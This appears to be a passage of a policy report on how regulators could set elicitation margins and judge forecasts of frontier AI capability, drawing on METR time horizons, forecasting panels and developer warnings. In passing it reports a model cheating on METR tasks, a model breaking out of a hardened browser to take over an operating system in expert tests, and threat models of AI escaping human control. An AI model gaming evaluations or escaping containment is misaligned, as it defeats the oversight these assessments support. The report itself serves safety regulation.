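An inability argument needs an upper bound on capability, but the developer has to build it from lower bounds, for every proxy on the curve as well as for the finished model. The effort behind the tests also varies widely. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of task length, did less for the others, and treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

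### Ways to set the margin

The simplest elicitation margin is a fixed multiple. A regulator could require every developer to assume a compute-equivalent gain of 5, which in the example means multiplying the forecast by about 2.8. Like a cap, this would treat every developer alike. But the number would be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer would benefit from eliciting its proxies badly, because the multiple would then apply to a lower forecast. The regulator would need to set a minimum standard of elicitation, or allow a smaller multiple for developers that had put more work into elicitation.

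A regulator could instead base the margin on past gains. The developer would measure an earlier model at release, measure it again a year later with the best methods then available, and apply the ratio to the planned model. An advantage is that the data come from the developer's own models in the domain in question. However, the measured gain will tend to be too small, because people stop working on a model once a better one appears.

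The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a predecessor's gains can be a poor guide to a new model's. If the score is treated as a success rate, OpenAI's two settings roughly quadrupled GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of success. The same increase in odds would have raised Astra's score from 62.7 per cent to about 87 per cent with the better harness, but Astra scored 98.6 at the same reasoning setting. The calculation is rough, because the two models played different sets of games and the score also rewards using few moves. Still, a reviewer who relied on Sol would have expected Astra to fall short of a perfect score by about nine times as much as it did.

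The third way is to assume only the best elicitation known at the time of approval, add a small margin, and set a date for a review. At the review, independent testers would apply any elicitation methods invented since approval, and the regulator would restrict the model if it had crossed the threshold. This avoids having to predict a year or more of progress, but it depends on the regulator still being able to act then.

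Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, allowed for gains after training by setting a low pass mark. Davidson and colleagues report that the company counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and a threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks. On a test with ten tasks, a model that succeeded at five of them one time in ten, and never at the others, would have met the threshold while failing 95 per cent of its attempts overall. The rule was meant to trigger safeguards while a model was still unreliable, before later improvements made it dangerous.

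GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the early versions also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with a procedure for external review. A risk report can take account of more than a pass mark can, including who will have access to the model. But an outsider can check a pass mark against the test results, while a margin in a risk report is clear only if the company sets it out clearly. A licensing body would probably want the margin stated as a separate number.

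### What a large margin costs

The hypothetical developer wanted to use ten times its previous training compute, with algorithms three times as efficient. The table gives the most compute it could use under different margins if the forecast multiplied by the margin has to stay within 40 hours.

| Gain the margin covers | Highest forecast that passes | Largest rise in training compute |
|---|---|---|
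| None | 40 hours | 38-fold |
| 3 | 20 hours | 13-fold |
| 5 | 14 hours | 8-fold |
| 20 | 6 hours | 2-fold |

With a margin for a gain of 20, the developer could barely double its compute, so in practice the margin would work as a cap. A margin for a gain of 5 would also block the planned run. If the real gain over the model's life were 2, the finished model would have reached about 26 hours, and the regulator would have refused a harmless model.

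Developers can reply that large margins are unnecessary because the gains shrink. Davidson and colleagues suspected that some improvements, such as taking a majority vote among many answers, could be made only once, and METR found little left to gain from better scaffolds on the models it tested. This is decent evidence about a well-tuned model doing familiar work, but weaker evidence about a planned model that its developer has not started tuning. Astra's scores show that a large gain can still come from changing a few settings.

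The other reply is that developers can watch for dangerous improvements. Davidson and colleagues think a developer that monitors its model's inputs and outputs, and limits access when it sees a risky use, may need a smaller buffer. This is reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, although a customer's scaffold runs on the customer's own computer, so the developer may see only ordinary requests. Monitoring does nothing once someone else has the weights, and METR gives this case as a reason for having a margin at all.

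The margin should therefore depend on who will hold the weights. If the company keeps them private, a small margin and a review every six months might be enough, provided that its security is good and the regulator can order it to withdraw the model. If the weights are published, nobody can withdraw the model after a bad review, so the margin would have to cover every improvement that people make for as long as they use it.

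## How forecasts of AI capability have fared

Knowing how far earlier forecasts missed helps a reviewer set a more sensible margin. Only forecasts made before the result was known should count, because a curve fitted to known results will look accurate. Published examples of such forecasts come from researchers extending a trend, panels of forecasters, and developers warning about their own models.

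### METR's trend line

Some researchers, including Owen and Pimpale, have forecast benchmark scores from compute and other inputs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) forecast from models' release dates alone. They estimated each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. The best models' horizon was about 50 minutes in March 2025 and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If the trend held, the horizon would pass a month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

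Eleven months later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours. Starting at 50 minutes and doubling every seven months gives only 2.5 hours by then. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that growth might have sped up in 2024, but even doubling every four months gives only 5.6 hours.

The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much it depends on details. The estimate falls to about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. It falls to 9 hours if Opus 4.6 is credited with passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, because the fitted curve becomes steeper, so a better performance can, awkwardly, lower the estimate. Still, the bottom of the interval is about twice what the seven-month trend predicted.

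In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured many of the same models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and cut one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent. A forecast of three hours for GPT-5 would have been too high on the old tasks and too low on the new ones. The growth rate changed as well:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
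|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Task length grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Forecasts built on METR's data change when the data changes. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster gives his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. That date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because of METR's new tasks.

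METR's trend then passed the range that its tasks can measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that it rates at 8 hours or more. The invented developer's 17-hour forecast and 40-hour threshold are both above 16 hours, so nobody could check either with METR's current tasks.

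### A bound used as a safety argument

In November 2025 METR used the trend much as a developer would in an inability argument. It had just measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, and it assessed whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by obtaining and keeping the resources to run outside human control.

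METR resampled its data many times to get a range of growth rates and starting points. It also allowed for OpenAI having similar models in private use before release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought either threat would require more than 20 hours, so it judged the risk very low.

This is a good example for a reviewer, because METR committed to an upper bound and published its assumptions. Some of these came from OpenAI, and METR did not verify them. The bound also assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute, the two events that a reviewer of a training plan most needs to consider.

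It is unclear whether the bound held. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, two months after the date the bound covered. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The lower figure is consistent with the bound. The Hugging Face break-in a month later did not amount to either of METR's two threats, so a regulator relying on even a correct bound would have had no warning of it.

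### Paid forecasters and a mathematics test

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI progress from professional forecasters, who earned money for accuracy. They predicted that the best model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would rise from 6.9 per cent to 12.7 per cent by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3 per cent, a level the forecasters had not expected until 2025.

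The size of the miss was partly luck. The result came from a single model, Google's Minerva, which was announced on the day the forecasts closed. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if Google had announced Minerva a day later, the forecast would have looked slightly too high.

But the forecasters would still have been wrong about how soon such a model could exist. The contest's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which might explain some of the error. Steinhardt therefore paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, using software without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for *2026*.

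Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) grades his own forecasts from July 2022. The record on MATH rose to 69.6 per cent, slightly below his median. The record on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, was somewhat above his median but well within his range. The commissioned panel missed badly on MMLU for a second time. In a separate tournament, superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other subjects, at first gave only a 5 per cent chance that the MATH record would pass 55 per cent in 2024, but it had done so by June 2023.

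Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a larger survey, of 421 people, with what happened. The medians were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 per cent forecast, 40.7 achieved), and for a test of machine-learning engineering. On Cybench, which uses professional hacking competitions, the median forecast was 62 per cent and the best score was 82.

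Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not sceptical about AI progress. Some apparently underestimated Cybench scores because they did not extend the existing trend, and others because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

The forecasters also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during the year, which it did. That one outcome is weak evidence that the forecast was poor. The reasoning behind it is more worrying, because many forecasters doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI also points to a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated that help.

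### Forecasts that came out too high

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. The 2025 survey forecast a best score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, but the actual best was 80.9. *AI 2027* forecast even faster progress. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* noted that the best score, then 75 per cent, would have to reach 85 within weeks to match the scenario. By Epoch AI's figures, no model had reached 85 by the end of the year.

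Steinhardt's first panel overestimated progress on an image-recognition test in which someone alters the pictures to fool the model. The test measures robustness, and a safeguard that users can trick is weak. In the same year, the panel also expected abilities to arrive later than they did, and both errors are bad news for a safety case.

The State of AI Report grades its own annual predictions and finds that its misses were mostly about timing. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It graded this a miss a year later, but the prediction later came true. Predicting something too early is a real error when a licence lasts a year, though a regulator who had prepared for such a run would not have wasted the effort.

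Developers can be too optimistic as well. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6 per cent. If Redwood is right, Anthropic's prominent forecast will soon prove too high.

Ajeya Cotra of METR has forecast both AI time horizons and ten practical milestones. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance that it would be between 15 and 40. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she abandoned that figure and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI systems had solved the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but none had organised a wedding. She judged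 that the milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had forecast, with mathematics well ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

Cotra adds that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Most benchmarks have the same bias, so forecasters may underestimate AI performance more often on benchmarks than on messier work.

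### Warnings from developers

A developer knows its own plans and sees its models first, so its warnings should be better than an outsider's extrapolation from past trends. OpenAI's warnings show that such warnings can be useful but come late.

In June 2025 OpenAI announced extra safeguards as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. On 10 December it announced, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), that it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity. A model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with a complex intrusion. OpenAI was planning this way because scores on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

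OpenAI gave no probability and named no model or stage of training. Two months later, in February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. Work on that model was probably well advanced in December, but the announcement also covered models whose training had not begun. A statement that a model "could" reach a level can hardly turn out wrong. OpenAI's statement was still useful, because staff could prepare safeguards without waiting for a test result, and a regulator could reasonably ask every leading developer to adopt the same assumption. But the assumption did not go beyond High, and within nine months OpenAI had a model at Critical, the next level up.

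On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical. This warning came much later in development and was based on tests of a model that already existed. By 1 September, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. OpenAI confirmed the rating that day. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

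OpenAI had twenty-five days between the warning and its confirmation to strengthen its safeguards. A reviewer of the training plan would have needed the warning before pretraining, many months earlier. None of these warnings came with a prediction made before the training run that produced the model. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 come closest, but they concerned general ability, and OpenAI published them only with the finished model.

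### Near trend overall, ahead in hacking

Claude Mythos Preview shows why a forecast of general ability is not enough. Dean Ball called it roughly on trend, but Anthropic held it back because of its hacking ability. METR's task lengths can't show how far ahead of trend it was, because METR added the model to its chart on the same day as the 16-hour notice.

The same pattern is easier to measure in the 2025 survey, where one group forecasting over the same year was right about mathematics but 20 points too low about hacking. Time horizons also vary by subject. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that they are fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. A reviewer worried about cyberattacks should therefore ask for a forecast of cyber ability with its own error bars, and give little weight to accurate forecasts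 in other subjects.

### Forecasts against outcomes

| Forecast | Lead time | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022: 12.7% | About 10 months | 50.3% | Too low |
| MMLU, June 2022: 57.1% | About 10 months | 68% | Too low |
| Altered images, June 2022: 70.4% | About 10 months | Somewhat less | Too high |
| Cybench, end of 2025: 62% | About a year | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025: 60% | About a year | 72.6% | Too low |
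| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025: 88% | About a year | 80.9% | Too high |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025: 40% | About a year | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Time horizon on the seven-month trend, February 2026: 2.5 hours | 11 months | About 12 hours | Too low |
| Upper bound for OpenAI's models, April 2026: 13 hours 25 minutes | 5 months | 11.3 or over 270 hours, measured in June | Depends on how cheating is scored |
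| OpenAI: new models could reach High in cyber | 2 months | First model treated as High in February 2026 | None |
| OpenAI: Astra might be Critical in cyber | 25 days | Confirmed | None |

The errors are easier to compare as odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The panel's forecasts were too low by a factor of 7 for MATH and 2.8 for Cybench, and too high by a factor of 1.7 for SWE-bench Verified.

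Steinhardt's first panel and the 2025 survey produced nine benchmark forecasts in total. Five were too low, two were too high and two were about right. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least five of the seven misses would be too low about 23 per cent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of bias. The sizes of the misses are better evidence, because the largest were all too low.

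Several of these misses also have a common cause. Minerva accounts for the MATH result, and the spread of reasoning models after 2024 probably accounts for much of METR's. People are also more likely to write about a forecast that failed dramatically than about one that was roughly right. The record supports the claim that forecasts of AI ability have tended to be too low in a period when progress was speeding up, but it doesn't show that they always will be.

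### The error bars to ask for

A reviewer should ask for a range with a stated probability and compare the *top* of the range with the threshold. METR's measurements alone are often uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction. Forecasting adds its own error. Over 11 months, the two versions of METR's trend were too low by factors of about 2.1 and 4.8, so a factor of 3 seems a fair allowance for a forecast a year ahead. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 3.7:

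e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 3.7

The top of the hypothetical developer's range would then be about 62 hours, above the 40-hour threshold, so the argument would fail. The top would stay below the threshold only if the developer's best estimate were under 11 hours instead of 17.

The developer can fairly object that METR extrapolated from other companies' release dates, whereas the developer knows its own compute and methods. It could justify narrower error bars by showing that its earlier forecasts were accurate to within that margin. Without that record, its confidence is poor evidence, since Steinhardt found that novice forecasters usually make their ranges too narrow. The developer should also file the reasons for its forecast. Steinhardt published his along with his numbers, and later saw from them that he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data.

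The calculation so far assumes that forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low. If the developer's past forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.5 on average, the reviewer should correct for that first, which lowers the highest acceptable estimate from about 11 hours to about 7. Widening the error bars instead would be a poor substitute, because the best estimate would still be too low.

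Forecasting too low matters more in a safety argument than in a sales forecast. A developer that overestimates its model may lose time and money, but one that underestimates it may train a dangerous model under safeguards meant for a weaker one. Errors that lean one way also don't cancel out over many approvals, so the reviewer would usually be approving models stronger than described. The developer also prepares the forecast and benefits when it is low. Any correction for this bias should be based on recent forecasts, because if progress slows, an old correction will start to block harmless models.

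The reviewer also needs to know what a time horizon means. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR expected models to complete tasks a quarter as long as their horizon 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a β of 1. At that value, a model with a 17-hour horizon would complete about 30 per cent of 40-hour tasks. The limit in the sample acceptance test for cyberattacks was 4 in 100. A developer could forecast the 17-hour horizon correctly and still fail the test, so it should file a forecast of the success rate on the tasks that the evaluators will set.
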